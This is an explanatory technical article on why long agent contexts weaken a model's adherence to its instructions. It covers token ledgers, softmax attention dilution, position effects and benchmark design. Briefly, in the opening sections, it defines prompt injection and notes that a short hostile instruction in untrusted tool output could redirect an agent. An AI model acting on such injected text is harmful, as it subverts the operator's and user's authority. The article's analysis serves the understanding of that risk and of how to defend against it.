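# Attention budgets in LLM agents: why added context weakens instructions, and what to do about it

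## What fills an agent's context window and why it is treated as a limited resource

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work through a task in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and then chooses its next action. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only one long text to work from, which contains the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. The text grows with every step, and most models use each part of it less reliably as it grows. In September 2025, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an essay by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this as a limited "attention budget" that every added token draws on. Builders of agents have adopted the metaphor. This loss of reliability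 also affects safety, because the rules that restrain an agent are in the same text as the web pages and files it reads.

### Tokens, the window and the agent loop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common rule of thumb counts one token for every four characters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this rule can be wrong by 20–40% for code, JSON (a format for structured data) and languages other than English. Agents read a lot of code and JSON. An exact count requires the model's own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

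The context window is all the tokens a model can read when it produces its next output. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as 1,000,000 tokens. Smaller models often have far smaller windows. In the *Davinci-Tool* (2026) experiments, the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B ran with a limit of 40,960 tokens for input and output together. On MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use, their sessions exceeded this limit, and the researchers could not record a valid score for either model.

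A session that hits the hard limit fails visibly. Tirmazi and colleagues also describe a softer limit, the "effective" context window, beyond which the model's reasoning gets worse than its users will accept. It is often much smaller than the hard limit, and no error message appears when a session passes it.

The model keeps nothing between one call and the next, so the program around it has to supply the whole text each time. Tirmazi and colleagues set out this loop as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and find the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents:

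1. The program assembles the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions.
2. It adds the user's message.
3. It sends all of this to the model, which returns a response and sometimes one or more tool calls.
4. The program adds the response to the text, runs any tools and adds their results as well.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a response contains no tool call. The program then shows that response to the user and waits.

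In one example, a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file called main.py. The model calls a tool to read the file, and the program adds the file's full contents to the context. The model then submits a patch and receives a confirmation. Finally, it runs the tests, and their long output pushes the context past the threshold for compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. This example involves one short request and three tool calls, but a single message can set off dozens of calls.

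### What the window holds and who wrote it

Five kinds of text share the window.

- The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, and the program places it at the start of every call. It usually covers the agent's role, its capabilities, what it must not do and the form its output should take. The one for Codex runs to several hundred lines.
- Tool schemas describe each tool's name, parameters and behaviour, so that the model can call it correctly.
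- The user's request sets the task.
- Tool output is whatever a tool returns: a web page, a file, a log, an error message.
- The model's own earlier turns include its messages, its tool calls and, in models that reason before they answer, the reasoning itself.

The last item can be large. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude Code running two open models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of tasks. With reasoning switched on, 46–68% of the tokens Gemma generated were reasoning, and these reasoning tokens stay in the window until the agent finishes the current request.

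The agent should trust and act on the system prompt and the user's request because the operator and the user have authority over it. It should use tool output, such as a web page or an email, only as information, because anyone may have written that text, including someone who wants to misdirect the agent. A prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats a passage in tool output as an instruction.

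It is harder to say how much trust the other two kinds deserve. An operator chooses the tools, but a third-party developer may have written them and their schemas, in which case they deserve as much trust as that developer. The model writes its own earlier turns, but its summary of a hostile web page can include the page's instructions along with its facts. Formatting marks show the model where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and nothing in a standard model's architecture stops a sentence in a log file from affecting the output the way a sentence in the system prompt does.

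### A ledger for one session

Suppose an agent has a 3,000-token system prompt and 20 tools, each with a 482-token schema. It makes 25 tool calls, each call returns 4,000 tokens, and the program removes nothing from the context window.

| Part of the window | Tokens | Share at the first call | Share after 25 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3,000 | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| 20 tool schemas | 9,640 | 76.3% | 8.6% |
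| 25 tool outputs | 100,000 | – | 88.8% |
| Total at the end | 112,640 | | |

The system prompt is still the same length, but its share of the context has fallen from almost a quarter to 2.7%. Most of that drop came early, and the share was already down to 9% after five tool outputs.

Published figures for schema size vary widely. Schemas average about 120 tokens in the datasets behind *NTILC* (2026), while Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search* gives 10,000–20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200–400 each. A five-server example in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* has 58 tools that take up about 55,000 tokens, or some 950 each. Size also depends on the tokenizer. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the same 120 tools of a cloud networking service take up 56,000 tokens with an efficient tokenizer and 166,000 with others. These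 differences don't change the ledger much. The system prompt would end at 2.8% with 120 tokens per schema and at 2.5% with 950.

Twenty tools is a modest number. Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 of these servers at random. Among the 195 that started, the median server offered 8 tools and the 95th percentile was 46. Two or three typical servers would therefore provide about twenty tools, as many as the ledger lists.

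The size of the tool outputs matters far more. If they were half as large, the system prompt would end at 4.8%. The ledger's 4,000 tokens is on the high side. The agent in *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), which itemises expenses in business software, gets back 500–3,000 tokens per call, though its complex tasks still accumulate 50,000 to more than 150,000 tokens over 15–30 calls. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Yuan and colleagues measured average contexts of 69,000–80,000 tokens and maximums of 146,000–166,000. The ledger therefore describes a session that is longer than average but well short of the extremes.

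The ledger also leaves out the user's request and the model's own turns. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. At that ratio, the model's own text would add some 19,000 tokens and reduce the system prompt's share to 2.3%. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), file-reading operations accounted for 76.1% of the tokens a coding agent used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that tool output also took the largest share in real sessions with newer systems, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

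Every call includes the whole text again, so the total input is much larger than the final window. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) states that each prompt grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, and the running total grows with the square of that number. The 26 model calls in the ledger add up to about 1.6 million input tokens. Caching removes much of the expense, since a server can store its work on text it has already processed, and Yuan and colleagues saw 85–99.5% of input tokens come from such a cache. Even with caching, the model's output still depends on all 112,640 tokens.

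The number of tokens a text takes up doesn't determine how much it influences the agent. Attention, the operation by which a model mixes information from earlier tokens, gives some tokens far more weight than others, and developers train models to prioritize system instructions. A system prompt that fills 2.7% of the window may still govern everything the agent does, and one line in a 4,000-token test log may determine the next edit. The ledger measures how much text surrounds the rules by the end of a session. Nearly nine-tenths of that text is tool output, which is untrusted.

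### Anthropic's budget argument

Anthropic's essay concludes that builders should treat context as "a finite resource with diminishing marginal returns", and most of its practical advice is about keeping the window small. It bases this conclusion on one observation about how models behave and offers three explanations for it. The attention budget has no unit or stated size, so a builder can count the tokens in a window but cannot look up how much attention is left.

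A model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, an effect called context rot. Anthropic cites needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. A report by the database company Chroma is also titled "Context Rot". According to Anthropic, the decline is gentler in some models but appears in all of them. That claim generalises from the models of 2025, and a later model that recalls equally well across its whole window would be a counterexample. The tests also measure only recall, so they do not show whether a model that can still find a rule in its context still obeys it.

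Records of agent runs fit this observation only loosely. Yuan and colleagues found that failed runs usually carried more context than successful ones. With Qwen in reasoning mode on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, failed runs averaged 79,200 tokens and successful runs 44,400. But failed commands fill the window with error messages, so the extra context may be a result of the agent's difficulties. On SWE-bench Pro, one Gemma configuration had longer contexts when it succeeded.

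The best-known explanation is that the number of token pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. In a transformer, the architecture behind these models, every token can attend to every other, which gives n² pairs for n tokens. (In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves the count but doesn't change how it grows.) In the ledger, the window grows about ninefold between the first call and the last, so the number of pairs grows almost eightyfold, from 160 million to 12.7 billion. Anthropic infers that the model's ability to capture all these relationships gets "stretched thin".

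The number of token pairs measures how much work the computer must do, not how well the model uses a long context. The computer processes every pair, which takes time and memory, but a model with perfect recall at every length would have just as many pairs. Lindenbauer and colleagues use the quadratic growth to explain why long contexts are expensive, and cite separate studies for the claim that models use them poorly. Even the primer *Context Engineering*, which follows Anthropic's reasoning closely, cautions that the growth does not make every long-context model fail at once. Some current models also avoid this growth in part of their network. The hybrid models that He and colleagues study replace full attention in some layers with a running memory that the model updates token by token, so the work in those layers does not grow with n². Any link between length and quality must have another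 explanation, such as the fact that attention weights must sum to one however many tokens share them.

Another explanation is that short sequences are more common than long ones in training data, so a model gets less practice with connections that span a whole window and, in Anthropic's account, has fewer parameters specialised for them. A developer could check how common each length is by counting, although Anthropic's essay gives no figures. The effect on the model is a hypothesis. If it is right, more training on long sequences should make the decline gentler, which would help explain why models differ.

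The remaining explanation concerns position encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in the sequence. A model trained only on positions up to 32,768 has never encountered position 100,000. Developers get round this by rescaling positions so that a longer text fits the range used in training. Qwen3-8B has a native length of 32,768 tokens, which YaRN, a rescaling method, extends to 131,072. In the simplest form of rescaling, a fourfold extension would turn position 100,000 into 25,000 and leave neighbouring tokens a quarter of a step apart. YaRN compresses the signal more selectively. Anthropic says rescaling somewhat degrades the model's understanding of position. The ledger's session would fit into Qwen3-8B only with this extension, but a model trained at full length would not have the problem.

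These last two explanations fit poorly with the essay's statement that scarce attention comes from "architectural constraints". The mix of training data and the choice to extend a model trained on short sequences to longer ones are decisions about training. If they account for most of the decline, developers can enlarge the budget, and advice based on one year's models may be too strict for the next year's.

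Anthropic expects the combined effect to be gradual, with models staying highly capable in long contexts but becoming less precise at retrieval and long-range reasoning. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) instead cites reports of a "reasoning-quality cliff" once more than about 70% of the window is in use. If performance depends on the share of the window in use, the ledger's 112,640 tokens are harmless in a window of 1,000,000, where they take up 11%, but well past the threshold in a window of 128,000, where they take up 88%. If every token draws on an attention budget, they reduce performance in both windows. The effective window of Tirmazi and colleagues is compatible with a gradual decline, since it marks the point where a particular user stops being satisfied.

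The essay sorts tokens by how useful they are to the task, not by who wrote them, and does not discuss untrusted text. On that view, a 4,000-token page uses the same share of the budget whether it comes from an attacker or the operator. A hostile 30-token instruction uses almost none of it, although it could redirect the whole session.

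## How added tokens reduce an instruction's influence inside the model

The attention weights in a transformer must sum to one, so every token added to the window takes some weight from the tokens already there, including the operator's instructions. Researchers call this attention dilution. It is the mechanism behind the budget metaphor, and a short formula shows how fast an instruction's weight can fall. Dilution is only part of the explanation, because models also lose accuracy when the number of competing tokens stays the same but the relevant text is further away. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests in which a model finds a fact or solves a problem, so applying it to rules that a model must obey is an inference.

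### The attention formula and a worked example

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do the same calculation with different learned parameters. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query vector. For every token it can read, it computes a key vector and a value vector. It then works in three steps:

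1. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This gives token i a score sᵢ, which is high when the key matches the query.
2. The softmax function converts the scores of all n tokens into weights: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).
3. The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer combines the results from all its heads and adds them to the token's vector.

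Suppose one token carries an instruction, and its score exceeds those of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all equal, by an advantage D. The competitors' common score cancels out, which leaves:

w = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

Each added token increases the denominator but not the numerator. With D = 8, e^D is about 2,981, so the instruction gets as much attention as about 2,981 competing tokens combined. This is a large share of the total in a short text but a very small one in a long text.

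| Tokens in the window (n) | Weight of the instruction with D = 8 | Advantage needed for a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 13.8 |

The last column comes from setting w to one half, which gives D = ln(n − 1). Each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by only about 2.3. Dilution is severe if a head's advantage stays fixed, but doubling that advantage would be enough to keep half the head's weight on the instruction as the window grew from 1,000 tokens to a million.

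In the 25-call session described earlier, the window grew from 12,640 to 112,640 tokens. A single token with D = 8 would go from 19% of the weight to 2.6%. Most rules are longer than one token, so they hold more of the weight. Thirty tokens, each with D = 8, would together hold 88% at the first call and 44% at the end.

In practice, competing tokens have different scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) treats the irrelevant scores as random and finds that the score advantage an instruction needs still grows with ln n, plus a term that depends on the average of e^score among the competing tokens. The highest scores contribute most to that average. In the example above, one token that matched the query as well as the instruction does would receive as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens. A short passage that resembles a rule may therefore reduce the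 real rule's weight more than a long log of unrelated output.

### The dispersion theorem and its conditions

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention eventually dilutes in every softmax head whose scores stay between two constants. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, each token's weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, so no token can keep a fixed share of attention as n grows.

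They then show that a transformer's scores do have such limits. The theorem has four conditions:

- The inputs come from a finite vocabulary.
- The network consists only of continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention layers.
- The head reads the whole input.
- The temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax, is above zero.

Under these conditions, the output of an attention layer is always a weighted average of values from a bounded region, so it stays bounded however many tokens the layer reads. The queries, keys and scores are then bounded too. For any small positive number ε, every weight in the head is below ε at some context length.

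In a small experiment, a single attention head trained to pick out the largest of up to 16 items put nearly all its weight on the right one. As the number of items repeatedly doubled, the weights spread out towards uniform.

The theorem does not say at what length this becomes a practical problem, because that depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two small open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across heads. The formula above, with D set to the spread, gives the most weight that any one token could receive. For a spread of 5.7, that is 7% at 4,000 tokens and 0.3% at 100,000. But the widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, which would allow a token to hold 96% of the weight at 100,000 tokens, and the widest in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which is enough for any window in use today. (These are upper limits, since the spread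 compares the best match with the worst one, and a rule's nearest competitor usually scores far above the worst.)

So the theorem allows a model in which a few sharp heads work well at every practical length. Mohsin and colleagues go too far when they call the shortfall in usable context a "mathematical necessity", because their proof covers only the case where the relevant token's score does not grow with length. But Veličković and colleagues show that learning sharper attention, with a wide spread of scores, requires large parameters, which encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score. They propose an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights when the model runs.

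### Dilution measured in a retrieval model

The most detailed measurements come from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes BlockSearch, a search model built from the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. Its prompt contains a collection of short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a query. The model must output the code of the document that answers the query. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which its top answer is correct. The researchers trained BlockSearch on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

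They also looked inside layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer. They measured how much of that layer's attention output came from the relevant document, and how often at least one of its 16 heads scored that document above all others. These are the results for MS MARCO, a set of web search queries:

| Documents | Recall@1 | Relevant document's share of layer 19's output | Queries where at least one head ranked it first |
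|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 8% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about 36%, but content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right one, and later layers received little else. At 10,000 documents, individual heads still located the right document far more often than the model named it. This measure favors the heads because it counts a success by any of 16, but 16 heads ranking at random would succeed for only about 0.16% of queries. So some of the information was present in the layer but did not reach the answer.

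Crowding explains only part of the fall. In the six heads of layer 19 that carry the search signal, the odds in favour of the relevant document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having twenty times as many documents alone accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a drop in the relevant document's score relative to the others. BlockSearch encodes each document separately, so a larger collection can hardly have changed the document's key. The query vector, which earlier layers built while attending to the whole collection, must have changed. This suggests that dilution in one layer degrades the query that the next layer uses.

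The test also became harder as the collection grew. The full collection contains 24 deliberately similar documents for every query, while the 500-document version consists mostly of answers to other queries. A conventional search model built from the same Qwen3-0.6B, which compares the query with each document separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. The gap between 20.2% and 0.2% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of dilution than the full drop from 95.8% to 0.2%. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, which Gollapudi and colleagues take as a sign that the collapse is not specific to their model. But its scores stayed within about four points of the conventional search model's at every size, so harder documents could explain most of its decline.

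### Repairs that sharpen or restrict attention

If dilution causes the collapse, changing the softmax should reverse some of it. Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes on the 10,000-document collection:

- **An extra constant in the softmax denominator.** This lets a head with no good match produce a small output. Recall@1 rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.
- **Scores multiplied by s·ln N, where N is the number of documents and s is a learned factor.** A document with advantage Δ then gets a weight of roughly 1/(1 + N^(1 − sΔ)), which stays high at any N as long as sΔ is above one. Recall@1 reached about 17%.
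- **A shortlist.** The model uses its own scores at layer 16 to choose 256 documents, and the layers after that read only those. Recall@1 reached 18.8%.

Scaling and shortlisting together raised it to 20.0%, almost level with the conventional search model. This is good evidence that softmax competition was the obstacle. But the shortlist may also have helped because its 256 documents matched the number the model saw in training. Even with scaled scores, the relevant document received only about 2% of the weight in layer 19's search heads.

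Another approach replaces the softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses α-entmax, which computes a threshold from the scores and gives zero weight to every token below it. An added token always reduces the weight of the others under softmax, but under α-entmax it leaves them unchanged if it falls below the threshold. With a scaling factor learned separately for each head, the paper's model recalled paired items with 95.3% accuracy in texts of 65,000 tokens after training on texts of only 64. The task was synthetic, and real text has far more borderline tokens. In a language model the team trained on web text, different heads learned very different scalings, so a single correction for the whole network may suit some heads badly.

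Computing a score for every token is slow, so several recent designs first choose blocks of text and then attend only within them. Two of them, NSA and InfLLMv2, always choose the same number of blocks. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves et al., 2026) instead uses α-entmax to choose more or fewer blocks depending on the query. Its models matched the accuracy of full attention at 75% sparsity. This shows that a model can do without most of its attention links, though removing them brought no clear gain in accuracy in those tests.

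Sparse attention does not guarantee steady performance as context grows, either. MSA-4B's score on the BlockSearch test fell from 93.8% to 16.0% despite sparse attention and extensive long-context training. In an agent, a head may also discard the block that contains a rule. The rule then has no direct effect on that head's output at that step, whereas full softmax attention would give it at least a small weight.

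### Attention weight is an imperfect measure of influence

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition mathematics problems in one response and scored only the last. Accuracy on the last problem fell in all five open-weight models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The frontier models were more resilient. Some of the failures may be answers that reached the token limit, which the benchmark counted as wrong.

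Golikov and colleagues also recorded attention in three of the open models as they solved the fourth problem. They added up the attention weights on the system prompt, the three earlier problems with their solutions, and the current problem, then averaged them over all heads and all tokens of the final solution. In the middle and late layers, 10–16.5% of the weight went to the irrelevant earlier problems. They call this pollution and blame it for the lost accuracy, but they did not test whether removing that weight would restore it. If the four solutions were about equally long, the earlier ones filled about three-quarters of the text, so the models had already filtered out most of that text.

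The deeper layers put up to 32.9% of their attention weight on the system prompt. That prompt was only two sentences asking for step-by-step reasoning and a particular answer format, so it cannot have supplied a third of the information the model needed at every step of a proof. The usual explanation is that an attention head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and that models learn to put it on the first few tokens, called an attention sink. A large weight on the system prompt can therefore mean that the head is following an instruction or that it is doing nothing useful.

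Averaging attention over heads hides their different roles. In BlockSearch's layer 19, six heads carried the search signal and six others acted as sinks. A rule could lose attention weight on average and still govern the output if the few heads responsible for it kept their attention concentrated on it and later layers used the information from those heads.

In the formula, a token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still have little influence if its vector is small. The output share that Gollapudi and colleagues measured accounts for the value vectors, so it is a better guide to influence than raw weight. To show that an instruction influences a response, an experimenter has to remove or change the instruction and see whether the response changes.

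### Losses that remain without competition

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether models fail on long inputs because they cannot find the relevant text. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The problems were sums of three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted the recitation as correct only if every token matched.

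With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, as many as with no filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller but still substantial. At 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral-7B, the other open model, lost 30 points on GSM8K. The researchers then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This removed the added competition for attention and left the distance between the evidence and the question as the only difference from the short version.

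| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because masking removes the extra terms from the softmax denominator. Llama's HumanEval score fell by 19.4 points with blank spaces as filler, and by even more with masked filler. One possible reason is that ordinary training never includes a gap of 30,000 positions with nothing readable in it.

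Du and colleagues also tested a variant with the spaces first and the evidence directly before the question, which kept the distance constant. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They conclude that length alone does harm, but no experiment removed competition and distance together. The masked version kept the distance, and this variant kept the spaces competing for attention. Llama encodes position as the distance between tokens, so masked filler placed before everything else should leave its calculation almost unchanged. It is hard to see how length alone could lower its score in that case.

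Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.3 are also old, dating from 2024, and small. Three larger commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 generally lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and improved by 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude Sonnet model lost about 5 or 6 points on three tasks and 67.6 on MMLU, which the study does not explain. The claim of perfect retrieval covers only the open models, because the commercial models sometimes refused to recite a long input and the researchers did not check their retrieval.

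They propose a remedy called recitation, in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence and then receives a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question answering in RULER, a long-context benchmark. Because the new prompt removes both the competing tokens and the distance, these gains do not show which of the two had lowered accuracy. Recitation also depends on accurate retrieval, since any condition the model fails to copy will be missing from the new prompt.

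### Position in the text and the scarcity of long distances

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) moved the relevant document to different places in a long input. Models did best when it was at the very beginning or end and clearly worse when it was in the middle. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh et al., 2024) reported the same U-shaped pattern in the attention weights of Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The first and last documents received more attention even after the researchers shuffled the order, so the weights depended on position as well as content.

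*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the curve to the model's architecture. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, information from an early token reaches the output by many more routes than information from a late one, and the number of routes multiplies with each layer. For a simplified network of H attention layers before any training, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through the text is (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With four layers, this gives 16 for a token 1% of the way in and 0.06 for one at the midpoint. The final token also has an advantage, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector and so passes the original information straight through. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model showed the predicted shape, and the trained version showed it too, with extra local spikes. Chowdhury measures how much a small change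 at each position alters the final state, not retrieval accuracy, and does not claim that training cannot overcome the bias.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, explain the U-shape differently. Training on tasks that require recall from the whole text produced an advantage for the beginning, training on tasks that require recall of recent items produced one for the end, and training on both produced the U-shape. The two explanations are compatible if the architecture creates an initial bias that the training data then strengthens or weakens. Of the two, a developer has more control over the training data.

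The U-shape favors a system prompt because it always comes first, but other research suggests that its distance from the end of the context works against it. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 13 open models in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* and found that most failures to retrieve a hidden number occurred when it was in the first third of the text, furthest from the question. Llama 3.1 8B performed much worse at distances above 90,000 tokens. By the end of the 25-call session, the system prompt is about 110,000 tokens away.

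They blame models' lack of practice with long distances between tokens, as Anthropic's essay later did in part, but they also give figures. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance. Even if every training sequence were full length, only a quarter of all pairs would be more than half the window apart. Many real documents are shorter, and in SlimPajama, a large collection of training text, the figure was below 20%. Less than 5% of pairs there were more than three-quarters of the window apart.

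An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models, one on sequences of 2,000 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,000. The model trained on longer sequences could retrieve reliably across 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. When they plotted this reliable length against how often that distance had appeared in each model's training, the two models' curves matched. They then changed the position signals of existing models so that distant tokens were encoded at distances that had been more common in training. Without retraining, seven open models gained an average of 18 points on a retrieval test. The number of competing tokens stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the change in distances.

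### Three causes under one metaphor

The attention budget metaphor covers three causes that respond to different remedies.

| Cause | What happens as the window grows | Closest thing to an isolated test | Remedy that targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | More tokens share the weights in each head | BlockSearch, which restarts the position count for every document and so keeps them all near the query | Sharper or sparse attention; fewer distractors |
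| Distance | The instruction is further from the point where the model is writing | Masked filler in Du and colleagues | A copy of the instruction near the end; changed position signals |
| Unfamiliar length | The model works at sizes it rarely or never met in training | The two training lengths in An and colleagues | More training on long sequences |

These causes overlap in practice. Long distances are rare in training, so a model may fail at 100,000 tokens because of the distance itself or because it saw few examples that long in training. BlockSearch keeps distance constant, but its largest collection is about 40 times the size of those it trained on, so competition and unfamiliarity increase together.

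Distinguishing the three causes matters most when a new model appears. Training on much longer sequences can make long inputs and long distances familiar, but the new model's attention heads still need a larger advantage to pick one instruction out of more text. Agent builders usually have no access to the attention weights and can only change the input. Deleting old tool output reduces all three causes at once, so an improvement does not show which one was responsible. Moving the rule within a window of the same length tests the effect of position, including distance. To test competition, a builder can keep the rule in place and replace unrelated text with the same amount of rule-like text.

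## Measuring how steeply a model declines as its input grows

Agent builders who cannot see a model's attention weights can still measure its decline by giving it the same task in texts of different lengths and recording how often it succeeds. How steeply it declines depends heavily on the task. Leading models of 2026 can look up a fact in half a million tokens almost without error, but they fail within 64,000 tokens when they have to keep a running count of values that change.

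### Setting up the test

A test of decline should keep the task fixed and change only the input's length, but many long-context tests don't. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) gives the example of Graphwalks, a benchmark in which the model explores a network of linked nodes. Longer inputs contain larger networks, so a lower score may reflect a harder problem rather than a longer text. The simplest fix is to write questions together with the passages that answer them, and to lengthen the input only with text that doesn't affect the answer. The test should also place each passage at several depths in the input, because the effect of position varies between models and tasks.

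Two numbers describe the result. The starting level is the score on short inputs, and the slope is the rate at which the score falls. Testers usually double the length from one run to the next, so a convenient unit is points lost per doubling:

slope = (score at the shorter length − score at the longer length) / log₂(longer length / shorter length)

A model that falls from 90% at 8,000 tokens to 70% at 128,000 loses 20 points over four doublings of input length, or 5 points per doubling. A model that falls from 60% to 55% over the same range loses only about 1 point per doubling but scores lower at every length. An average slope can also hide a sudden drop, so the builder should also keep the score at each length.

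Small samples can produce false slopes because, with 100 answers per length and a score near 50%, chance can move the result by about 10 points in either direction. Testing six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 20 questions each placed at five positions, takes 600 calls and about 25 million input tokens. This is enough to detect a fall of 25 points across the range, but not a difference of 5 points between neighbouring lengths. Asking the same questions at every length removes some of the noise.

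### Why single-fact needle tests mislead

The original needle-in-a-haystack test, from 2023, hides a sentence, the needle, in essays by Paul Graham. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching words. Those shared words probably give the needle a large enough score advantage to survive dilution. Near-perfect results on this test led many people to assume that models handle long inputs evenly.

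RULER, a 2024 benchmark, widened the test to 13 tasks covering retrieval, tracing a chain of links, aggregation and question answering (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). The tester chooses the input length, and in the question-answering tasks RULER reaches that length by adding passages that do not contain the answer.

NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores fell significantly as the input grew. Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so the test mixes knowledge with retrieval. This affects scores on short inputs more than how steeply they fall, because a model that answers correctly in a short text evidently has the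 knowledge.

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed in *HELMET* that many developers still relied on needle tests or on an arbitrary subset of tasks, and that it was unclear whether either reflected real use.

The choice of task can affect scores more than the choice of model. Mai and Attia ran models from five companies on the same five tasks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels, 88% of questions that needed one passage and 70% of those that needed several. On MRCR, which asks for one of several near-identical items, it scored 21.4%, and the best model scored 25.6%. Their leaderboard covers a single range of lengths, so it doesn't show how quickly scores fall as inputs grow. Its ranking also closely matched the same models' ranking on general ability (a correlation of 0.90), which suggests that a score at one length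 mainly reflects how good a model is overall.

### Chroma's study of 18 models

Chroma's July 2025 study, which made "context rot" a common term, covers 18 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma sells software for retrieval, which means searching a collection and giving the model only the relevant passages, so the company benefits if customers distrust long inputs. But it published the study's code, so others can repeat the work.

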